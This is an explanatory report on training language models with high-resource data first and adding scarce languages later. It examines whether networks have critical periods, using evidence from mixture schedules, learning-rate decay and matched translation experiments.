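# High-resource data first: staged training of language models and the question of critical periods

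## What staged training is and what a critical period would be

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a mixture of languages and domains, some of which have far more data than others. One widely used web collection holds more than 13 trillion characters of English and less than one billion of Gaelic. Staged training means changing the mixture at set points during training. The version this report examines starts with only plentiful data, usually English, and adds the scarce languages or domains later.

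Whether it is wise to train on high-resource data first depends partly on how early training affects a network. In biology, a critical period is an early window in which experience has effects that later experience cannot undo. For example, covering a kitten's eye in infancy leaves it with poor sight in that eye. If networks also have critical periods, performance in a language left out of the first stage might never catch up, however much data in that language is added later.

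### How a training run works

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions, so a lower loss means better predictions.

A step is one update of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The training program computes the loss on a batch of text, works out which change in the weights would lower it (the gradient), and moves them slightly in that direction. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per batch, so training on 100 billion tokens took some 47,684 steps. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and a run can resume or branch from any of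 them.

An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. Large runs typically make a single pass over plentiful text. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* that the order of the examples then determines which ones shape each part of the run. Scarce data runs out before training ends, so the program has to start another pass.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Many large runs now warm it up, hold it and then let it decay. According to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the warmup guards against instability from the large gradients of an untrained network, most of the learning happens in the stable phase, and the decay phase helps the weights settle. In the training of *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, the rate rose to 0.0025 over 6,000 steps and stayed there for 40,000.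 It was cut to 0.0005 when progress slowed, then fell linearly to zero over the last tenth of the 715,000-step run. An example that arrives during the decay phase moves the weights less than it would have at the peak rate. Late in training, then, the network has already learned a lot and its updates are also small, so experiments on timing have to separate the two effects.

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Common optimisers keep running averages of recent gradients, called the optimiser state. When the training data changes, these averages still reflect the old data. A learning-rate reset raises the rate again when a new stage starts, usually with the averages cleared. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) takes this approach in a recipe that adds layers to a network in phases. Each phase inherits the weights and estimates the averages afresh.

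### Scarce data and the two forms of the schedule

In *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) note that whether a language is high-resource or low-resource depends on the model's capacity as well as on the amount of training data. Hindi, for example, was low-resource in their translation experiments, which had 313,748 English–Hindi sentence pairs, but not in their language-modelling experiments, which had 75 billion characters of Hindi.

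A fixed mixture works badly when English is paired with low-resource languages. English needs a long training run, during which the model sees the small datasets so many times that it memorises them and gets worse on new text in the same languages (overfitting). A high-resource-first schedule trains on English alone for a long first stage and leaves the low-resource languages for a shorter second stage, which can end before the model overfits.

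The second stage can take two forms. In a joint second stage, which Choi and colleagues recommend, the model trains on the scarce data and the high-resource data together. In the other form, the classic recipe of transfer learning, the scarce data replaces the high-resource data. This risks catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of earlier learning when training moves to other data. The usual defence is replay, which means mixing old data back in, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) shows in experiments that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting.

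Keeping the old data in the second stage also means that the new data must enter earlier. If the scarce data makes up 10% of a fixed budget, it enters for the last 10% of the steps when it has the second stage to itself, but for the last 20% when it shares the stage equally with the old data. In general, it enters after a fraction 1 − a/g of the run, where a is its share of the whole budget and g is its share of the second stage. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs on this trade-off, mostly with web text first and mathematics second. A mixed second stage gave the lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate decayed throughout, but mathematics alone did best when the rate was constant. A comparison of the two forms therefore means little without the learning-rate schedule. Choi and colleagues similarly found that,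 without a learning-rate reset, models learned newly introduced languages extremely slowly because the rate had already decayed.

### Temperature sampling

Someone still has to choose the shares, whether for a joint second stage or for a run that includes every language from the start. Sampling in proportion to supply leaves the scarce languages almost invisible. The usual remedy is temperature sampling. If p_i is the natural share of language i, its share of the training examples becomes

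q_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + … + p_n^(1/T))

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T grows the shares approach equality.

Choi and colleagues used five languages from mC4, a multilingual web collection, and chose T = 3.33 for their fixed mixture after trying several common values. The shares can be calculated from raw sizes instead of proportions, since the total cancels. Raising each size in billions of characters to the power 1/3.33 gives 17.35 for English, 3.66 for Hindi, 1.53 for Swahili, 1.47 for Gujarati and 0.94 for Gaelic. These sum to 24.94, and each language's share is its number divided by that sum.

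| Language | Characters (billions) | Natural share | Share at T = 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,396 | 99.4% | 69.6% |
| Hindi | 75 | 0.56% | 14.7% |
| Swahili | 4.1 | 0.030% | 6.1% |
| Gujarati | 3.6 | 0.027% | 5.9% |
| Gaelic | 0.8 | 0.006% | 3.7% |

The English dataset is 16,745 times larger than the Gaelic one, but English gets only about 19 times Gaelic's share of training. The Gaelic data therefore repeats often, so by the time training has covered 1% of the English, it has gone through all of the Gaelic about nine times.

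Raising T also hurts performance on high-resource languages. In tests for *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), raising T from 1.43 to 3.33 lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 3.55 to 3.22 on a low-resource language but increased it from 7.47 to 8.42 on a high-resource one. The developers cared more about the high-resource result and decided not to boost the low-resource languages. A lower T changes the mixture only slightly. In the Southeast Asian mixture of *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), T = 1.21 reduced English from 94.3% to 89.7%. Another option is to cap repetition directly, as *UniMax* (2023) does by spreading the training budget as evenly as possible without exceeding a set number of epochs for any language.

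### Why this is not curriculum learning

Starting with English and adding Gaelic resembles teaching the easy material first, as in curriculum learning. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) defines that idea formally. Each example has a weight between 0 and 1 that may rise during training but never fall, the diversity of the mixture (its entropy) must increase, and every weight must end at 1. In the paper's language-model test, the first pass through Wikipedia used only passages made up of the 5,000 most frequent words, and each later pass added 5,000 more, up to 20,000. The average log-rank of the correct next word finished at 2.78, against 2.83 without the curriculum, a small but statistically significant improvement.

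A second stage that trains on English and the scarce languages together follows the rule that weights never decrease, since English keeps its weight and the scarce languages gain weight. A second stage that drops English breaks the rule. The more important difference is that a curriculum orders data by difficulty, while a high-resource-first schedule orders it by how much is available. English comes before Gaelic because there is more English text, not because English is easier.

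In practice, it is hard to order text by difficulty without also ordering it by domain. Elgaar and Amiri sorted a fixed set of text samples by linguistic measures such as word frequency. This also shifted whole domains, putting computer code and programming questions early, medical abstracts near the middle, and general web pages late. An apparent effect of "difficulty" in such a run could be an effect of domain order.

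### Forgetting and plasticity

A network can perform poorly after a change of data because it has forgotten what it learned earlier, or because it has lost plasticity, the ability to learn something new within a fixed training budget. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) measure plasticity with a probe in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They train a model on a cycle of eight languages, copy the checkpoint, train the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and record how fast the loss falls. They then discard the copy and continue training the original. If the Vietnamese loss falls more slowly after later cycles, the model has lost plasticity. They also reset the optimiser at each change of language, so that the effects of its stale averages are not mistaken for a fault in the weights.

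A network can forget much of what it learned and still learn new things as well as before. The forgotten knowledge may also remain in the network. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose recall of old facts collapses during training on new ones, recovers as that training continues, and then gradually declines for good. Relearning tests are therefore useful, such as the one in *Lost but not erased* (2026), which retrains speech models on a language they have apparently lost and counts the steps they take to reach a set accuracy. Quick relearning suggests that the models kept traces of the language that an ordinary test would miss.

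### Four claims about early training

"Early training is critical" can mean any of the following:

1. Order: the sequence of the data changes the final model.
2. Persistence: early harm remains however long later training lasts.
3. Timing: the same exposure matters more early than late.
4. Self-closure: the window closes because of learning itself.

A high-resource-first schedule only makes sense if the order claim is true. Persistence and timing threaten the schedule if they hold for the languages it leaves until later. Self-closure matters for the remedy.

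To show that order matters, researchers must train models on the same examples, the same number of times and with the same budget, changing only the sequence, and find a difference at the end of training that exceeds the spread between random seeds. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), easy-to-hard ordering gave a model with half a billion parameters (weights) an early lead under most measures of difficulty, but the model trained in random order had caught up or nearly so by the end of 10 billion tokens. The ordering mostly sped up learning without improving the final result. Order effects also need not favour early data. In catastrophic forgetting, for example, training on new data erodes what the model learned from earlier data.

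Testing whether damage persists requires a deficit experiment, which degrades the input for a limited time, restores it, and measures the damage that remains. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, blurred the images at the start of training and then trained on clean images for 160 epochs, as many as the undamaged control had. A performance gap that stops shrinking while clean training continues suggests lasting damage, but no finite run can show that the gap would remain however long training went on. The result also depends on the training recipe. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and almost closed the gap by resetting the learning rate to its starting value.

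For language data, Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, in effect define a primacy gap, which is the final loss on a target after starting with other data minus the final loss after starting with the target. They define it in the limit of endless later training, so it measures persistence. At a finite budget, the gap is harder to interpret. Their English-first models train on English in both halves of the run, while the others train on it mainly in the second half, so part of any gap may simply reflect less training on English. Harwani and Zheng regard each half as largely long enough for convergence, and interpreting the gap as persistent depends heavily on that judgement.

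Testing the timing claim requires a sliding-window experiment, which applies the same brief exposure or deficit at different points in otherwise identical runs and plots the final effect against the starting point. The learning rate should stay constant, or early data will count for more just because the updates were larger. The effect need not peak at the very beginning of training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) removed single examples from a toy network's training for short stretches. The effect was largest at the stage where their measure of influence peaked, which was when the network began to learn a new distinction. The same example could help at one stage and do harm at another. If timing has a strong effect but later training can still repair the damage, the right term is a sensitive period.

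Self-closure means that learning itself closes the window. The rival explanation is a timetable that runs regardless of what the learner takes in, such as the maturation of a brain or the programmed decay of a network's learning rate. To rule out a timetable, researchers can check whether the window still closes with a constant learning rate and fresh optimiser state. They can also train the network on noise, so that time passes without much learning. If learning closes the window, it should stay open longer under noise.

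*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) sets out two explanations for critical periods in human language. On the experiential account, learning drives a network's units towards extreme values, after which even large errors barely change the weights. This is called entrenchment. The strong form of this account holds that any successful statistical learner must develop a critical period, so a single model that learns well without developing one would refute it. The strong innate account holds that critical periods require inborn constraints, so a single general-purpose learner that shows the effects without such constraints would refute it. Both strong forms could be false, because some learners might develop a critical period through learning alone while others do not.

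## How released models stage their data

Developers of large models often change the data mixture during training, though usually to raise its quality rather than to add languages. In the standard pattern, the model trains first on a huge collection of general web text, then on a smaller mixture with more mathematics, code and carefully filtered writing. Feng and colleagues studied this pattern in 2024 as "two-phase pretraining", and many developers now call the second phase mid-training. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, name OLMo 2, Phi-4 and LongCat-Flash as examples. Because good text is scarce and models forget earlier data, it seems sensible to train on the best text last.

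A high-resource-first schedule saves scarce languages for late in training, as other staged schedules do with the best text. Released models show which schedules developers are willing to use for an expensive run, but seldom whether the order helped. A company that has trained one model on trillions of tokens rarely trains a second on the same data in a different order, so most published recipes describe a single run. Comparisons with other companies' models don't isolate the effect of the schedule, because the models also differ in data, size and much else.

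### The design decisions

The simplest way to order languages in a staged run is by how much data each has, starting with the most. It also helps if the early languages prepare the model for the later ones. *MMBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that starts with Icelandic and then quickly learns Faroese, a close relative.

The supply of scarce text limits how early the second stage can begin. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, repeated 1.7 billion tokens of Icelandic to get 3.9 billion. If Icelandic made up 1% of a second stage, that would be enough for 390 billion tokens of training. A longer stage would need a smaller share of Icelandic or more repetition. Developers disagree about how much repetition is safe. Bergmanis and colleagues stopped at 2.5 passes, while Marone and colleagues wanted to avoid more than five. In practice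 the last boundary falls late, three quarters of the way through training in TildeOpen and about 97% of the way through in mmBERT.

The developer then sets each language's share of the data within each stage. With temperature sampling, they can raise the temperature T at each stage boundary to give lower-resource languages a larger share. The later stages also need some replay of earlier data. In mmBERT's broadest final mixture, for example, English still makes up 10% of the tokens.

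Developers also have to fit the boundary between data stages to the learning-rate schedule. They have introduced new data while the rate was at its peak, when decay began, and after the rate had fallen. The timing affects how much the model learns from the new data.

To compare mixtures with little compute, developers usually take a checkpoint, continue training it for a short decay phase (often called annealing) on a candidate mixture, and compare the result with the same short run on the ordinary mixture. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, tested machine-translated question-and-answer text this way. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for another 100 billion tokens, either on their default web mixture or on a mixture in which the translated text made up half. The translated text raised the average score on a reading-comprehension test from 82.2 to 83.5, and the Kazakh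 score from 72.9 to 77.1. They used only 10 billion tokens to test data about particular regions and cultures, and the score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 60.1 to 64.0.

An annealing test like this uses a small fraction of the compute of a full run, and the comparison is fair because both copies start from the same weights. But it only measures how the data affects a network that has already learned a great deal, so developers who choose their mixtures this way will tend to find data that works late in training. A dataset that doesn't help during annealing might have helped at the start, and one that helps a lot might have worked just as well if spread over the whole run.

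### Adding languages at the end: mmBERT and Marco-MoE

mmBERT is the clearest case of a model that holds scarce languages back. It is an encoder, a type of language model that represents text for tasks such as classification and search instead of generating it. Its training covers 3 trillion tokens in three phases, and at each boundary more languages join and the sampling becomes flatter.

| Phase | Tokens | Languages | Sampling exponent | Equivalent T | English share |
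|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining | 2.3 trillion | 60 | 0.7 | 1.43 | 34.5% |
| Mid-training | 600 billion | 110 | 0.5 | 2 | 12.1% |
| Decay | 100 billion | 1,833 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 10.2% |

The exponent, which is 1/T in the temperature sampling formula, applies only to the multilingual web text, not to sources such as code or scientific papers. The 50 languages added in mid-training each have more than 200 million tokens of text. More than 1,700 others appear only in the last 100 billion tokens, while the learning rate falls from its peak to 2% of that value.

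Marone and colleagues ran the decay phase three times from the same point, once with a mixture that favoured English, once with the 110 languages of mid-training, and once with all 1,833. (For their larger model, they then merged the weights of the three versions.) To see what the late languages gained, they found two good tests in languages that only the broadest mixture contained, Tigrinya and Faroese. They trained each version to answer questions in English and then tested it on questions in the new language. Scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

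The 1,833-language version scored 12.1 points higher than the 110-language version on Tigrinya, a rise of 68%, and 15.4 points higher on Faroese, a rise of 26%. Those percentages imply that the 110-language version scored about 18 on Tigrinya and 59 on Faroese. It could already answer many Faroese questions without any planned exposure to the language, presumably because it had learned related Scandinavian languages, but it could answer far fewer in Tigrinya. Both gains are smaller than the roughly twofold improvement reported in the paper's introduction.

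The gains are large for so short a phase, and they count against the strongest version of the critical-period worry. After 2.9 trillion tokens without planned Tigrinya data, the network could still learn some Tigrinya quickly. But the experiment does not show whether late introduction beats early introduction, because one version of the model got Tigrinya late and the other never got it. To test that, Marone and colleagues would have had to train another model on the same Tigrinya text spread over all three phases. They also changed other things between phases, including data quality and the proportion of words hidden from the model during training (30%, then 15%, then 5%). They explain that the scale of pretraining kept them from testing this masking schedule outside the decay phase.

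Marco-MoE is a pair of text-generating models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Training runs for 5.1 trillion tokens in four stages. The first covers English and 19 other languages. The second raises the share of Chinese and of reasoning data. The third, which starts at 4.1 trillion tokens, adds nine languages: Bengali, Czech, Urdu, Kazakh, Greek, Romanian, Hungarian, Nepali and Azerbaijani. The fourth adds a large amount of synthetic multilingual text. The table gives average benchmark scores for the larger model, Marco-Mini, at the end of each stage. The non-English shares come from adding up the datasets that Jiang and colleagues list.

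| Stage | Tokens (trillions) | Learning rate | Non-English data | English score | General multilingual score | Cultural and regional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2.4 | 0.00047, constant | 30% | 59.4 | 40.6 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 2.4–4.1 | falls to 0.00001 | 30% | 63.5 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| 3 | 4.1–4.6 | falls to 0.000006 | 62.5% | 63.7 | 50.3 | 63.2 |
| 4 | 4.6–5.1 | falls to 0 | 87.5% | 63.7 | 52.1 | 65.0 |

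The general multilingual score rose by 4 points in stage 3, when the nine languages were added, and English performance did not decline. The new languages may not explain the gain, since the same score rose by 5.7 points in stage 2, when no languages were added and the non-English share stayed at 30%. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of that earlier gain to the falling learning rate. In stage 3, several older languages also made up a larger share of the data, and the averages include those languages.

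A bigger problem for studying critical periods is that Marco-MoE did not start from random weights. Jiang and colleagues built both models from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model from a multilingual family trained on 36 trillion tokens. The nine languages were new to the Marco-MoE recipe, but Qwen3's training data may well have included them.

The staged design did make it easier to add languages. When the team wanted a version with 35 more, including Hindi, Swahili, Yoruba and Finnish, they resumed from the checkpoint at the end of stage 2 and trained for another 1.4 trillion tokens with new mixtures. They did not have to repeat the first 4.1 trillion. The 64-language version scored 63.6 in English, against 63.7 for the original. A developer might reasonably introduce languages late for this flexibility, even if it made the final model no better.

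### Starting with a balanced mixture: Gamayun and TildeOpen

Gamayun, a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 12 languages with a focus on Russian, instead used more English later in training, raising its share of tokens from about 37% in the first stage to about 70% in the second. Its developers reasoned that a balanced start would lead the model to represent different languages in compatible ways, so that what it later learned from good English text would carry over to the other languages.

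Unusually, *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* compares its model, which began with a balanced mix of languages, with one trained on more than 70% English from the start. During the first stage, the English-heavy model led on English benchmarks and the balanced model led on multilingual ones. After the switch to the second stage, the balanced model caught up in English and kept its multilingual lead.

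The balanced model saw more non-English text overall, which can explain the multilingual result without reference to timing. It also caught up in English despite having seen less of it, so at this scale the early months of mostly non-English training did no visible lasting harm to English. That is hard to reconcile with a strict critical period for the main language.

However, when the developers changed the language shares, they also cut the noisy web text of mC4 from 64% of the data to 16%. If the comparison model did not get the same improvement in quality, better data could explain some of the catching up. Another of their tests shows how hard it is to separate the effects of language and data quality. They trained small bilingual models and kept adding text in the second language. Extra Russian text steadily improved performance in Russian, but beyond a certain point, extra Chinese text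 did little for Chinese and did more damage to English, which the developers attribute to the poor quality of the Chinese web text. The 12 languages also all have a fair amount of text available (the developers describe Thai as their low-resource example), so the results are weak evidence of what would happen with a language like Gaelic.

TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, combines both directions. Bergmanis and colleagues divided its 2 trillion tokens as follows:

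- 150 billion tokens (7.5%) with roughly equal shares for all languages
- 1.35 trillion tokens (67.5%) closer to the natural proportions
- 500 billion tokens (25%) with roughly equal shares again

The long middle phase uses the large supply of English, French and German text, most of which would go unused if every language had an equal share. The short opening phase gives every language some early exposure, as a developer worried about critical periods would want, although Bergmanis and colleagues justify it only as a way to balance exposure. The shares in the two balanced phases cannot be exactly equal, because an even split of their 650 billion tokens among 34 languages would give each about 19 billion, and the whole run contains only 3.9 billion tokens of Icelandic and 1.1 billion of Maltese.

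The finished model writes well in smaller languages. Professional editors found less than one error per 100 words in its Latvian, compared with about three for EuroLLM, another European model, and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. Gemma 2 did much better on questions of factual knowledge. Bergmanis and colleagues credit their sampling strategy for the strong language scores. They may be right, but TildeOpen also has its own tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), designed to treat the main languages equally, its own filtering, and a much smaller share of English than EuroLLM. They report no TildeOpen run with a constant mixture, so the contribution of the three phases is unknown.

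### Keeping all languages throughout: LilMoo and Apertus

A staged recipe can keep the mix of languages roughly constant and change the quality of the documents instead. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *RAISING BARS, NOT PARAMETERS*, trained two versions of LilMoo, a Hindi model with about 0.67 billion parameters. The single-stage version trained for five epochs on Hindi alone, with a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve. The multi-stage version used about half Hindi and half English in each of its three stages and gradually raised the share of the best documents. The two training runs were similar in length, at 376 and 356 billion tokens respectively.

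The multi-stage version scored higher overall, 9.94 against 8.70 on a scale where zero is roughly chance and 100 is perfect. The gain can't be credited to staging alone, because that version also had English data, stricter filtering of the Hindi and a different learning-rate schedule. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, a set of science questions on which accuracy rose from 25% to 29%. On the other five, the two versions were within about one percentage point of each other. English educational text seems at least as likely an explanation as the order of the stages. Fatimah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the experiments needed to isolate the effect of the curriculum.

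Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, is the largest example of a broad language mixture. Its 15 trillion training tokens cover 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the data is in languages other than English. Training has five data phases, but the last one is meant to raise data quality. It starts at 13.5 trillion tokens, when the best sources are added and the learning rate begins to fall.

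The final phase worked as expected for the 8-billion-parameter model, but in the larger model the loss did not start falling noticeably faster and benchmark scores did not jump. The main hypothesis in *Apertus* (2025) is that the peak learning rate was too low, so the model was still learning from the previous mixture when the new one was introduced. The team had no time to test this. Whatever the cause, a change of mixture that works for a small model can do little for a large one trained on the same data.

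### Does learning-rate decay waste late data?

Most of these recipes use their most valuable data when the learning rate is low. Lowering the rate reduces the noise in the updates, which is why models improve so quickly in the decay phase, but because the updates are smaller, the model also learns less from the data it sees then.

Luo and colleagues tested the conflict directly by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens of web text, either in random order or sorted from the lowest quality score to the highest. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on good text. With the usual learning rate decay, most of that advantage disappeared, and it shrank further as the decay became longer or deeper.

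They found two remedies. One is to stop the decay early, at about a third of the peak rate instead of close to zero. The other is to keep the rate constant and average the weights of the last few checkpoints, which cancels much of the noise without making the updates smaller. Combining sorting, milder decay and averaging raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random order with standard decay, a modest gain that takes almost no extra resources. *Puro-2B* (2026), a low-budget model, has since used a version of the method, resuming from a late checkpoint, holding the learning rate fixed and averaging six checkpoints.

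*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* provides the most thorough evidence on sudden changes of mixture. It compares mixed and unmixed second stages, and in 19 sets of runs it also varies when the learning rate starts to decay. In every set, the best result came from introducing the new data at the full learning rate, keeping the rate high for most of the remaining steps, and lowering it only near the end. The best decay covered the last 40% of the period after the new data entered in an ordinary 630-million-parameter network, and the last 20% in a mixture-of-experts model. Starting the decay as soon as the new data entered was worse in every case, and for the mixture-of-experts model it was worse than having no decay at all in the three main settings.

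Other work also suggests that the best place for good data is before the very end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured a finished model's loss on every batch it had trained on, in the original order. The lowest point of this curve marks the data that the model retained best. With a schedule that suddenly dropped the learning rate, the lowest point came just before the drop. The researchers then trained new models with a block of high-quality code at different positions, and the position at the curve's lowest point worked best. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that when the learning rate falls steadily to zero, the finished model similarly has its lowest loss on batches from slightly before the final phase.

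The learning-rate schedule can determine whether data introduced late in training helps. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model for which the share of curated text was raised in the last 10% of training. This produced the best score, 38.10, when the learning rate had been held constant until that point. It made the model slightly worse under a cosine schedule, in which the rate has already fallen a long way by then. The report suggests that the rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture, but does not test this.

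Lowering the learning rate as far as possible by the end of pretraining may also make later fine-tuning less effective. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and found that those trained without learning rate decay did better after fine-tuning on example answers. A developer who plans to add more languages after release might care about this more than about the loss at the end of pretraining.

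All of this evidence comes from text quality, mathematics, code or fine-tuning. If it carries over to new languages, some of the recipes above use their scarce data better than others. mmBERT adds its last 1,700 languages at the peak learning rate, although the decay begins immediately. LilMoo gives its best documents a larger share while the rate is still high, and the decay covers only about half of the last stage. Marco-MoE adds its nine languages when the rate has already fallen to about 2% of its peak, so Marco-MoE training never makes a large update on any of them. Jiang and colleagues could check how much the low rate hurts performance on these languages by returning to their stage-2 checkpoint and adding the same nine with a learning-rate reset.

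## Experiments that hold scarce languages back until late

The models trained with scarce languages held back until late were released without a matched comparison run that included those languages throughout. For their 2023 paper, Choi and colleagues trained many matched pairs of models, with and without the delay, and their results are the clearest evidence for a high-resource-first schedule. In 2022, translation researchers at Meta had tested a schedule with several stages. Both teams found that holding data back could help scarce languages, and they attributed much of the benefit to less overfitting.

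### French first, Romanian later

The main experiment uses a small translation network, with three layers that process the English sentence and three that generate the translation. The high-resource task is translation into French, with 40.9 million sentence pairs, and the low-resource task is translation into Romanian, with 610,320. In the staged runs, the network trains on French alone for 400,000 steps. Choi and colleagues then reset the learning rate and the optimiser state and train it on both languages for another 50,000 steps. The fixed-mixture runs train on both languages for all 450,000 steps.

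Comparing a schedule with a single fixed mixture would be a weak test, because nobody knows in advance what share Romanian should get, and a larger share usually raises the loss on French. Choi and colleagues therefore tried nine shares, from 10% to 90%, and five learning rates, and plotted each model's final loss on French against its final loss on Romanian. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both languages and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front, the curve of best available trade-offs. In theory the front covers every possible setting of the weights, but in practice it covers the models that someone has trained. A schedule that simply favoured Romanian would land elsewhere on this curve, so a schedule counts as an improvement only if it lands beyond the curve.

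The staged runs went beyond the trade-off curve for fixed mixtures. Their best models translated into Romanian clearly better than any fixed mixture, "without completely sacrificing" French, so the gain is at the Romanian end of the curve. According to Choi and colleagues, many specialised methods for training on several tasks at once had failed to beat fixed mixtures in earlier tests of this kind.

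The same result appeared with Hindi, which has much less in common with French than Romanian does, and in a network with twice as many layers. The best models also had higher BLEU scores, a standard measure that compares a translation with a human reference, and the gain was larger for Hindi than for Romanian.

### How often each run repeats the Romanian data

Choi and colleagues give two main reasons for the improvement. The first is transfer. A network that already translates English into French starts the second stage with a lower Romanian loss than an untrained network. The second is that the network learns more from each Romanian example when Romanian makes up a larger share of the batch, and a short second stage allows a large share without overfitting.

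The best Romanian results came from a 40% Romanian share in the fixed mixtures and a 50% share in the staged runs. If a batch of 1,024 means 1,024 sentence pairs, the fixed mixture made about 302 passes over the Romanian data (450,000 × 1,024 × 0.4 / 610,320), and the staged run made about 42 (50,000 × 1,024 × 0.5 / 610,320).

| | Fixed mixture | Staged run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that include Romanian | 450,000 | 50,000 |
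| Best Romanian share in those steps | 40% | 50% |
| Romanian examples seen | 184 million | 26 million |
| Passes over the Romanian data | 302 | 42 |
| French examples seen | 276 million | 435 million |
| Passes over the French data | 6.8 | 10.7 |

The staged run did better in Romanian with one seventh of the Romanian training. To match its 42 passes over the Romanian data in 450,000 steps, a fixed mixture would need a Romanian share of about 5.6%. The lowest share Choi and colleagues tried was 10%, which gives about 76 passes. But the fixed mixtures with 10%, 20% and 30% Romanian all did worse in the language than the one with 40%, so reducing repetition did not help by itself. A network that sees little Romanian in each batch also learns it slowly. The staged run avoids this trade-off by concentrating the Romanian data in a short stretch at the end.

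A newer study suggests that 302 passes is extreme. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 language models on fixed mixtures of plentiful and scarce text. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. Overfitting depended on the number of passes, regardless of how the mixture produced them. Bigger models overfitted after fewer passes but reached a lower loss before then.

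Both numbers for Romanian are above that range, but a small translation network trained with dropout is too different from these language models for a direct comparison. Sedova and colleagues' results are more useful for judging when a second stage is worthwhile. If training on a fixed mixture would repeat the scarce data only five or ten times, there is little overfitting to prevent, so one of the two reasons for staging mostly no longer applies.

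### Ruling out other explanations

Staged runs change the timing of the Romanian data, but they also raise the learning rate again at the start of the second stage. To test whether this alone explained the gain, Choi and colleagues took fixed-mixture models at the point where the staged runs switch, reset them in the same way, and continued training on the same mixture. These restarted models performed far worse than the staged ones.

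Another possibility is that the French stage simply acts as a regulariser, something that discourages a network from memorising. Some evidence supports this: the staged models had a higher loss than the fixed-mixture models on the Romanian training data but did better on new Romanian text. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, is a more direct regulariser. The staged runs used a dropout rate of 0.1. Raising the rate in the fixed-mixture runs did not produce models as good as the staged ones, so French seems to contribute something that stronger regularisation does not.

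Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, found something similar in language models. With 200 million tokens of Arabic, they compared adding English data with tuning the learning rate and weight decay, a regulariser that shrinks the weights. In a 1.43-billion-parameter model, adding English lowered the loss on Arabic by 12.9%, and tuning lowered it by 3.1%. The best mixture for that model was 90% English. English was present from the first step, so the experiment doesn't test staging, but it does support keeping the high-resource data when the scarce data is added.

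Choi and colleagues also tested that choice by training on Romanian alone in the second stage. The network forgot much of its French, as expected. It also overfitted and ended up worse in Romanian than the networks that kept training on French. At least in this setting, training on both languages in the second stage is better even for a developer who cares only about the scarce one.

The most informative control replaces Romanian with Chinese, which has 26 million sentence pairs. The networks trained either on French for 300,000 steps and then on both languages for 300,000, or on both languages for all 600,000. Staging did not improve the trade-off. The final loss in each language depended on how much of that language the network had seen. A fixed mixture with equal shares makes only about 12 passes over the Chinese data, so there was no overfitting for a short second stage to prevent.

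The Chinese experiment also bears on critical periods. After 300,000 steps of training on only French, the network learned Chinese about as fast per example as an untrained network, and it started from no worse a point. If a critical period had ended during the first stage, the network should have learned Chinese less well. Choi and colleagues expected the staged model to catch up with the best fixed-mixture model in Chinese after another 300,000 steps, but they did not run those steps.

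Their experiments show that the training schedule matters, which is a slightly weaker claim than their conclusion that the order of the data matters. The best staged run used far less Romanian and over 50% more French than the best fixed mixture, so the two runs differ in how much of each language they used as well as when. A cleaner test of order would run the same two stages in reverse, with 50,000 joint steps first and 400,000 steps of French afterwards. The network might well forget its Romanian, in which case the benefit of the original order would come partly from avoiding forgetting, and not only from transfer.

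### Five languages and a larger model

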